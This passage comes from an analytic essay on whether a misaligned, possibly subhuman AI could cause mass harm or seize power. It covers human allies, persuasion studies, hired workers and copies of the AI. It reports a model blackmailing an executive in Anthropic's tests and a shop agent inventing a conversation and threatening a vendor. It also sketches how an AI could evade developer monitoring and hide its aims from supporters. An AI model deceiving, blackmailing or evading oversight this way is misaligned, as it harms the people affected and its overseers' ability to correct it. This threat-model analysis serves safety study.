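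The same data make Hitler's survival of the 1939 and 1944 bombings look less remarkable, although both bombs came close to killing him. About four in five of the attempts that Jones and Olken collected failed to kill the leader. At that rate, a ruler would survive two independent attempts about 64 percent of the time.

### The people who tried and failed

Selecting cases by their outcome does not weaken premise 1, because one example is enough to show that something is possible. But premise 2 is about causes, and successful cases alone cannot show what caused the success.

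Suppose that 1,000 people of ordinary ability and ten of exceptional ability try to seize power in their countries. If one in 500 of the ordinary people and one in ten of the exceptional people succeed, two ordinary people and one exceptional person take power. Exceptional ability makes success fifty times as likely in this example, but someone who studied only the three who succeeded would find that most were ordinary and might conclude that ability hardly matters.

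To see how much ability matters, we would need to know how many people at each level of ability had tried, and for most of the cases in the table nobody knows. Some people who failed also seemed better placed than those who succeeded. In March 1920, armed units backing Wolfgang Kapp, a senior German civil servant, occupied Berlin and drove out the government, which was far more than Hitler achieved in Munich three years later. A general strike and officials' refusal to cooperate ended Kapp's coup within five days. Few people outside Germany remember him or cite him as an example of how dangerous a man of ordinary intelligence can be.

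People of modest ability who succeed in causing mass harm have usually had unusual luck or help, and others of the same ability without that luck or help would probably do worse. The cases can therefore show that modest ability is enough in favourable circumstances, but they greatly overstate how often people of that ability would succeed.

Studies that include the failures avoid this problem. The Swedish data include losing candidates, who scored lower than the winners. The Palestinian data include failed suicide attackers, who were younger and less educated than those who succeeded. In both samples ability was associated with success, which no one would expect from the table alone.

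### Repeated attempts

Persistence can make up for a low chance of success on each attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
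| 10% | 65.1% | More than 99.9% | Practically certain |

An actor who fails 99 times out of 100 will probably succeed at least once in 69 attempts. After the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed Margaret Thatcher's hotel in 1984 and failed to kill her, it said "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and they are not if they share a fault. Suppose a plan has a 90 percent chance of containing a mistake that makes every attempt fail, and a 10 percent chance of being sound, in which case each attempt succeeds one time in ten. The first attempt then has a 1 percent chance of success, as in the middle row of the table. But the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only 10 percent, rather than the 63 percent the formula gives, and further attempts hardly increase it. Aum's biological programme probably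 had such a fault, and sixty more attacks with the same material would probably have done no better than the first six.

Defenders also learn from failed attempts. If the chance of success starts at 1 percent and halves after each failure, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is just under 2 percent. The IRA failed again in 1991, when it fired mortars at Downing Street while Thatcher's successor was meeting his cabinet, and it never killed a prime minister.

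A failure can also end the campaign altogether. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure brings a 10 percent risk of arrest or death, the chance of ever succeeding is about 9 percent:

*p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)] = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

Here *c* is the risk that a failed attempt ends the campaign. The formula gives a long-run chance of success of 100 percent when *c* is zero and 2 percent when *c* is 50 percent. Kaczynski's isolation kept *c* low for 17 years, whereas Hitler's 1923 coup could easily have been his last attempt.

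Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, so their chances may improve, though Aum Shinrikyo's biologists never worked out why their attacks failed. Persistence helps most when attempts take little effort or money, failures go unnoticed and each attempt differs from the last.

### Does intelligence bring power?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that writers on AI confuse intelligence with power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world. Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because he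 gets his authority from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, not because he reasons better than everyone else.

Patel accepts that an AI could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he argues that training AI systems on tasks such as coding does little to develop them. He thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to win through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI outwitting everybody.

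*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a related distinction between an AI system's capability and its power to change its surroundings. It argues that people can limit that power even as capability grows, for example by giving a system access only to what it needs for its task. The essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes their diagram of two routes from greater capability to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence assume that greater capability brings greater power almost automatically, so they concentrate on controlling the more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

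In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raised similar doubts four years before Patel ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She compared a Stone Age genius, who might spend all day getting a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up. Within a single society, Grace thinks, intelligence brings only modest advantages. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

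An AI could learn much of what people know by reading the internet. Grace points out that a person's power also depends on a job, legal rights, pay and other people's attention, which people might not grant to AI systems. If the owners of an AI keep what it earns, it will not grow rich by working. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating, so her argument does not show that they would stay weak. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

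Depending on other people also exposes a clever planner to their mistakes and lies. Adam Elkus makes this argument in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), using Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as his example. Putin planned it with a small circle of advisers and needed accurate reports about how Ukrainians would react. Informants, spies and officers instead reported what he wanted to hear, much as Asahara's deputies did in Aum. Elkus thinks an AI that relied on people would have the same problem, including with people who cheated it for money. His example is stronger evidence about takeover than about mass-casualty harm, because Putin failed to take control of Ukraine but the war he started has killed hundreds of thousands of people.

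One answer to Patel is that political skill is a kind of intelligence. Stalin had to judge which officials would be loyal and when to turn on an ally, and people differ in how well they make such judgments. This is a fair objection to the claim that power takes no ability. But it changes the meaning of "intelligence" from what tests measure to the ability to achieve goals, which undercuts the argument from history. It also leaves open whether AI systems have political skill, though they might acquire it from the vast amounts of human writing they learn from.

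Critics also object that a weak correlation doesn't rule out a high minimum level of intelligence. They ask whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Similarly, the tallest professional basketball players are not always the best, but almost all of them are tall, so it would be wrong to infer that height hardly matters. Judge and colleagues corrected for range restriction, but this only partly answers the objection. The correction assumes that the relationship has the same shape outside the sample as inside it, which would be false if there were a minimum.

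Grace considered a version of this objection, that people are too similar in intelligence for comparisons among them to show what a large difference would do. She replied that the human range can be wide. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves may be between 400 and 2,800 points. That is a reasonable answer for chess, but the second figure is very uncertain, and chess players start each game with equal pieces and no allies.

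Her reply is less helpful for a subhuman AI, because the minimum level of ability matters most for an actor that lacks some basic ability altogether. The politicians and managers in these studies could all remember last month's plans and recognise when a plan was failing, as could most of the people in the table. The AI research agents that stuck with a failing approach for days could not reliably recognise that it was failing. A correlation among people who all have such abilities cannot show how far an actor without them would get.

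## Whether a misaligned AI could recruit human allies

Hitler, Hong and Cortés could have done very little alone. Critics of the analogy argue that the men were dangerous mainly because other people were willing to obey or help them, and that the analogy leaves this out. On this view, an AI could match all three in ability and still be fairly harmless, because nobody would knowingly help a machine that meant to kill people or rule them.

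### One pair of hands

The reply rests on an old idea in political theory. Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, like any of his subjects. The eyes he uses to spy on them and the hands he uses to beat them belong to other subjects. La Boétie argued that a tyrant will fall as soon as people stop supporting him, so they don't have to attack him.

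He also described how a tyrant arranges this support. The tyrant listens to five or six people, 600 people profit under those few, and 6,000 more hold offices under the 600. Each layer obeys the one above because it benefits, so the tyrant has to win over only the five or six at the top.

The philosopher David Hume restated the idea in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that the governed always have superior force because they far outnumber their rulers, who have nothing to support them but opinion. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards like men, by what they believed. Fear could not be the original source of his power. One man can physically overpower only a few others, and people fear a tyrant only because they expect others to carry out his orders.

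The argument looks even stronger when applied to AI, which has no hands and depends on people to generate its electricity, make its chips and repair the buildings it runs in. Some of those people can also switch it off. It shares no family, religion or homeland with anyone. People who disagree about nearly everything else would still share an interest in stopping it, and anyone who joined it would be helping something that might have no use for them afterwards. If tyrants fall when people withdraw their help, then an AI that nobody helps could never gain power.

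But La Boétie wrote his essay because he was puzzled that so many people did obey, often to their own great harm. His argument shows that a ruler needs helpers, but it doesn't show that they are hard to find. Refusing to help also takes coordination. The general strike in 1920 defeated Kapp's coup because millions of people stopped work together. An AI wouldn't need most people on its side either. Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and Asahara did most of his killing through a few dozen people.

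### What followers supply

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, developed La Boétie's idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's power has six sources, all of which depend on cooperation: authority, people, skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs, material resources, and the means to punish. Concealment and the correction of errors, which Sharp did not list, also mattered in the historical cases.

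| What followers supply | Historical example | What an AI might need people for |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and skill | Two young generals rebuilt Hong's army | Physical work, until robots can do it |
| Force | Prussian police under Göring | Arresting or fighting people, unless it controls weapons |
| Legitimacy | Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor | Orders that officials accept as lawful |
| Concealment | Aum members turned police away from their compound | Keeping owners, auditors and police from noticing |
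| Correction of errors | Al Qaeda replaced trainees who could not learn to fly | Noticing that a plan is failing |

The last row matters most for a subhuman AI. The research agents described earlier stuck with failing approaches for days, and a competent human partner might have told them to stop. But followers do not always give such warnings. An AI that frightened its helpers or paid them by results could well receive the same kind of false reports that Asahara and Putin did.

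### Why people join

Sharp thought people obey out of habit, fear, a sense of duty, self-interest or indifference, or because they identify with the ruler. An AI could use some of these motives more easily than others.

It is harder for an AI than for a human leader to get people to identify with it, because it cannot truthfully claim to be a fellow German or a fellow Hakka. But it could pretend to be a person online, or take up a cause that people already identify with. Most of Hong's soldiers hardly knew him and joined because they had the same enemies as his movement.

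Rewarding allies is easier. An AI with access to a company's budget or stolen money could pay people, and it could offer software, research or advice to those who valued them more than cash.

An AI without enforcers could still try to frighten people, because someone who knows a secret can threaten to reveal it from anywhere. Hume's argument suggests that such an AI could not frighten anyone, but he was thinking of bodily strength. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, AI models handled email at a fictional company. When Claude Opus 4 found that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs of one version of the test. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and no real person was threatened. The tests show that models can make such threats, but not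 that people would give in to them. A blackmail victim also has a strong motive to go to the police.

People who join for a future reward have to believe that they will get it. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, uses selectorate theory to explain why such promises can be hard to believe. The selectorate, of size *S*, is everyone with a possible say in who rules. The winning coalition, of size *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, and its members receive private benefits. A challenger can promise them the same benefits, but will choose a new coalition after taking power, and a defector's chance of a lasting place in it is only about *W*/*S*.

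Suppose supporters value each year's benefits at 0.9 times those of the year before. From next year onwards, staying loyal is worth 0.9*g*/(1 − 0.9), or 9*g*, and defecting is worth *W*/*S* times as much. In a dictatorship with a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of 100,000, defecting is worth only 0.09*g*, so a challenger has to offer nearly nine years' benefits up front. If the coalition is half the selectorate, the challenger has to offer only four and a half years' benefits.

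An AI that asks people to help it take power is in the challenger's position, and its promises are worth even less. Once it had won, it might not need human supporters at all, in which case *W* would be zero and a promised share in its rule would be worth nothing. To recruit people, the AI would have to reward them in advance, build a record of keeping smaller promises, or hide that it was seeking power.

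But people sometimes misjudge such offers, as Papen and the Tlaxcalans did. Selectorate theory describes what well-informed supporters should do, but a recruiter can look for people who are badly informed or desperate.

### Changed opinions

The best evidence on whether AI can win people over comes from experiments on political persuasion. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. For one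 model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

In that experiment, training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Having a second model pick a small open model's most promising reply at each turn raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the small model had help from a more capable one. Even so, much of the persuasive skill seems to come from technique, which a system could have without being especially good at reasoning.

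Tailoring arguments to someone's stated views and background added less than half a point, on average, to the models' persuasive effect. This is some evidence that an AI could not find the one argument that would persuade each person, at least in a short conversation.

In an experiment published in Nature, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100 and that about a third of this lasted a month. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The chatbots' effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, presumably because fewer people had firm opinions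 about it. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this may have made them harder to persuade, but they had also agreed to listen.

AI now persuades people in text conversations better than very skilled humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people who competed in the first two studies outperformed the AI once the researchers allowed for chance.

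The AI's advantage came from quantity. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half on each, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

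The same study followed people for longer than earlier studies had, and after five to ten months the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A recruiter who needs helpers for a year would have to keep talking to them, as Asahara did through his recorded sermons.

### From opinions to costly acts

Getting someone to take a risk requires much more than changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to take small actions. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. It also raised donations by eight pence and got people to click a screen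 about two more times, out of a possible 100, to earn money for a charity. The clicking result disappeared when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

How much an AI changed people's opinions did not predict how much it changed their behaviour. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign a petition. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

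This makes the opinion experiments a poor guide to recruitment. It also suggests that an AI looking for active help would do better to find people who already want something similar, as Cortés did, than to convert its opponents. Its prospects would then depend on which causes already have supporters. Few people support killing millions, but a takeover might have more potential supporters if the AI presented it as a victory for their own side.

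In the final study by Wagner and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

All of these acts were small, legal and over in minutes, and the people who did them were taking paid surveys. By contrast, Feng Yunshan spent years among strangers for Hong's sake, and the hijackers of 2001 gave their lives. No ethics board would approve an experiment on whether an AI can talk people into serious crimes, so evidence about acts like theirs has to come from individual cases.

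### Users attached to chatbots

Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A court sentenced him to nine years in 2023. In the weeks before the break-in, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika, which he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Chail was psychotic when he broke in, and he had looked for work that would bring him close to the royal family before he created the chatbot. The chatbot seems to have encouraged a plan he already had, without having any aim of its own.

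Attachment to a chatbot can also bring many people together. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no notice. Users protested, many saying they had lost a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. About 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it.

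The campaign is evidence that people will act to keep an AI system running, and it changed a large company's decision for six months. GPT-4o's warm and flattering manner was enough to prompt it, without the model having to plan anything, and some of its admirers used it to help write their appeals. But they signed petitions, cancelled subscriptions and posted complaints, which required little sacrifice, and OpenAI ignored them the second time. There were no reports that any of them tried to steal the model or sabotage the company.

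Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, described Reddit users whose chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical personality and claimed to be conscious. From about April 2025, these users began to describe themselves and the chatbot as a pair with a shared mission. Some published prompts meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots, or saved text they hoped could revive their own. Others wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez, who had read large numbers of their posts, thought that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among these users.

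If she is right, people were spreading a chatbot personality roughly as missionaries spread a faith. The chatbot need not have been very intelligent for this to happen. Personalities that happen to make users copy them will become more common, as chain letters do. The users could also carry text from one conversation to another, which the chatbot could not do itself.

However, Lopez looked for people who showed the pattern, so her account cannot establish how common it was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Chatbots had written many of the posts, some users may have been playing a role, and she could not check their medical histories. There is also no good evidence that the personalities had lasting aims. Like GPT-4o's defenders, these people mostly wrote and posted text. Hong's first converts also began by preaching, but they had a community around them and were fighting an army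 within a few years.

### People hired by AI agents

People can work for an AI for pay without being devoted to it, and AI agents have begun to pay people. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude could email Andon Labs to request workers, paid by the hour, to restock the shelves. At one point it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to look for another restocking service. The helpers worked for the company running the experiment, so Claude did not have to find or persuade them.

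RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers. It soon had far more people willing to work than jobs for them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 active listings on 20 February, when RentAHuman claimed 539,000 registered workers. The home page also advertised 12,049 "bounties", which appears to have been the total number of places for workers in all listings to that date. Even that would be only one place for every 45 registered workers. RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles in its own description of the site, *Hire humans for any task*. Registering is easy, and many of these people may never have done a job.

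Most of the employers are human too. *Hire a human*, an article in El País (Pérez Colomé, 2026), describes a man in Budapest who earned $70 for holding a sign for two hours. The sign said that an AI had hired him, but the customer was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. The researcher Iman YeckehZaare analysed 779 listings and found that 676 (87 percent) were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as an agent or bot. Nobody can verify the labels from public data, so the true share could be higher or lower.

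Agents may ask for somewhat different work than human clients do. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. Seventy-five percent of the listings labelled agent or bot called for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of those labelled human. This is consistent with agents hiring people mainly for things they cannot do themselves, but the comparison was exploratory and the sample was not random.

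El País reported that someone in Porto earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the listing gave no reason. So at least some people will do a harmless task for an unknown customer without knowing its purpose. They also don't have to trust the customer to pay, because RentAHuman advertises escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the job is done. For small jobs, escrow removes the problem of promises that selectorate theory identifies.

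*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through people hired in this way. That is plausible if each worker's task looks innocent. It is much less plausible for work that is obviously criminal or takes months of skilled effort, because workers have no reason to stay once they become suspicious, and the platform has records of the job and the payment. Money would solve part of Aum's problem by letting an AI hire qualified specialists instead of relying on believers. But Aum also had money, and its need for secrecy still kept it away from outside experts.

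### People who favour handing over decisions

Some people might give an AI power because they think it would use it well. In a 2021 survey of 2,769 people in eleven countries by IE University in Spain, 51 percent of the European respondents favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. But saying so in a survey, like signing a petition, takes little effort. When the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament in 2024 as "AI Steve", promising to vote as users of his chatbot wanted, he received 179 votes.

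*Synthetic political actors*, a study of AI candidates and AI-led parties, reports that early examples were often artistic or protest projects, but that recent ones have tried to contest elections and mobilise voters. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Its legal powers were unclear and people remained responsible for it, but a government had given an AI an official title without the AI having to seek one.

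Some people who build AI also support the idea. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that AI would succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published in November, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees held this view. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that the expectation that humanity will hand over authority was very common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them welcomed it.

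Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The reasoning is that once an AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing deaths, as a self-driving car might be, refusing to use it means more people die. Amodei added that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

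Amodei rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He argued that Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its story. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, although Castro reports that he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight.

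Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals opposed the view Mills described. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of taking positions for commercial and political reasons while building much the same products. His complaint has some merit, since all three companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

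The people Mills described want to give authority to systems they expect to be safe, and Anthropic told her that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Nobody in this dispute proposed helping a misaligned AI. The allies objection depends on whether people could tell a misaligned system from a safe one. An AI that hid its aims well might receive authority from people who would have refused it if they had known. People would then obey it because of its position, and it would not have to recruit anyone. Delegating tasks carries a smaller version of the same risk. A manager who would never let an AI run the company might still let it choose suppliers, screen job applicants and write the reports that the board reads.

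### Risk, secrecy and informers

Each of these groups could give an AI some of the help that Hitler and Asahara got from their followers, but large crimes and seizures of power also require people who stay loyal when they are in danger. Hired workers can leave at any time, and the effects of persuasion fade within months. Asahara controlled his followers through isolation, confinement and mutual surveillance. An AI could keep in constant touch with its helpers and might monitor their phones, but it would need other people to confine anyone. Devoted users are the most likely to accept danger for an AI, but so far there are only isolated cases like Chail's, in which the user was not serving any plan of the chatbot's.

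A plan gets harder to keep secret as more people know about it. If each of *n* allies independently has a probability *r* of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Chance that each ally reports | 10 allies | 100 allies | 1,000 allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

Al Qaeda limited how many people knew the September 11 plot by telling most of the hijackers the full plan only after they had reached the United States. An AI could likewise tell each helper as little as possible, although people who do not know the plan cannot correct mistakes in it. People who are not allies can also inform on a plotter, as Ted Kaczynski's brother did even though Kaczynski had no allies.

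Recruiting strangers adds to the AI's risk of being caught, because people who refuse can report the approach. Suppose an AI contacts a million people, one in 10,000 agrees to do something seriously illegal, and one in 1,000 tells the police or the AI's developer. The AI gains 100 recruits, more than Asahara had for his weapons work, but it also prompts 1,000 reports. These rates are invented, and many early reports might lead to no action, as happened with the complaints about Aum. But contacting many people helps a recruiter only if those who refuse don't report it or nobody takes their reports seriously.

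Asahara could give orders in a private room, but a developer may record every conversation with an AI that runs on its computers. To avoid detection, the AI would have to use language that a monitor would not recognise as suspicious, or first move to computers that the developer does not control. If investigators found one suspicious conversation, they could search for similar ones with other users, and the developer could then restrict or withdraw the model everywhere at once.

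Open recruitment for a plainly harmful aim therefore looks very difficult for an AI with no position and no protected place to work from. It would do better with people who thought its aims were good, because they would see no crime to report and might defend it against critics. But the AI would have to hide its real aims from these supporters, who could turn against it unless, like the Tlaxcalans, they found out too late.

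## Whether copies and other AI systems could replace human followers

Human helpers can quit, make mistakes or go to the police, so a misaligned AI might rely on other AI systems instead, starting with copies of itself. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with enough computer chips can run it many times at once. If copies could do what followers did for Hitler and Hong, the AI would depend much less on finding people willing to help.

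### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in his Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could still defeat humanity. He assumed that they could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer, and that they would turn against people and work together, though he left the reasons they would do so for another essay. He thought they could then win because they would soon rival humanity in number and resources. He compared them to a large and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

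His estimate of their number depends on how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it. He adapted figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing an AI would need to transform the economy. Training would take about 10³⁰ operations, each a single step of arithmetic, and one running copy would use about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the total running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

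10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The developer could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each. That is 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at about 5 billion, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. A copy that ran around the clock would also work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee.

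Karnofsky treated this as only a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run AI more cheaply, so their number could grow to billions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If so, they could do the work of at least ten million people, although Amodei notes that the physical world might slow them down.

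The figure of 317 million depends on how much computing each copy needs. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her number would leave 32 million copies. He replied that her central assumptions as a whole would give more copies, because they also increase the computing needed for training. But many models now reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, there would be about 3 million, still more than the number of active soldiers in any army.

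### When each copy is less able than a person

The same division works for a subhuman AI, and there could be even more copies because a weaker model would probably be cheaper to run. But several later steps in the argument depend on what each copy can do.

Copies can pay for more copies only if each earns more than it costs to run. An AI that writes excellent software might manage this even if it is poor at long plans, but customers will not keep paying for work that people have to redo. Research on cheaper AI also depends partly on choosing what to try, and the research agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues did this badly. In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies also have to avoid being shut down while people are trying to stop them. Adding copies increases the chance that one of them will make a mistake that exposes the rest.

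Large numbers can make up for low ability only in some kinds of work. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, won an internet game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, even though several strong young players were advising them. Adding more weak players would not have helped the crowd much, because moves in chess depend on one another and a majority of weak players can't reliably recognise the best move. Numbers help far more when a job splits into separate parts and someone can easily tell good work from bad. One success among many copies may then be enough.

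*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a takeover like Karnofsky's is plausible but doubts that huge numbers of copies are critical to it. That seems right for an AI in a powerful position, since a few copies that controlled a country's weapons would be more dangerous than millions that answered customers' emails.

### What teams of agents did in 2026

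AI agents already work in large teams, with varying amounts of human direction. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search of DNA databases by about 950 Claude agents. People gave them a single prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), and the agents finished in 21 hours. Zhang (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, that they narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It compared the repeats with known families, searched the literature and referred the find to human reviewers.

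This job suits a large team because each agent can examine different sequences, and only one has to notice something. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs look only for features someone has specified in advance. Experts have to find anything else by eye, and there are too few of them to keep up with the databases.

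People did more of the work after the search. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report as stating that the search ran "without human intervention", but that the researchers then directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. People also did all the laboratory work. The search used 949 sessions and 215.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), or about 227,000 tokens per session on average. This suggests that no single agent had to follow a very long plan.

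It is unclear who found the enzymes first. A University of Copenhagen researcher said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, directed its agents more closely. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) concerns the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had published the proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean version was 43.1 million lines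 long and departed from the published arguments in 34 noteworthy places where the team had to resolve a problem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people and explains that the agents started from a blueprint they were given.

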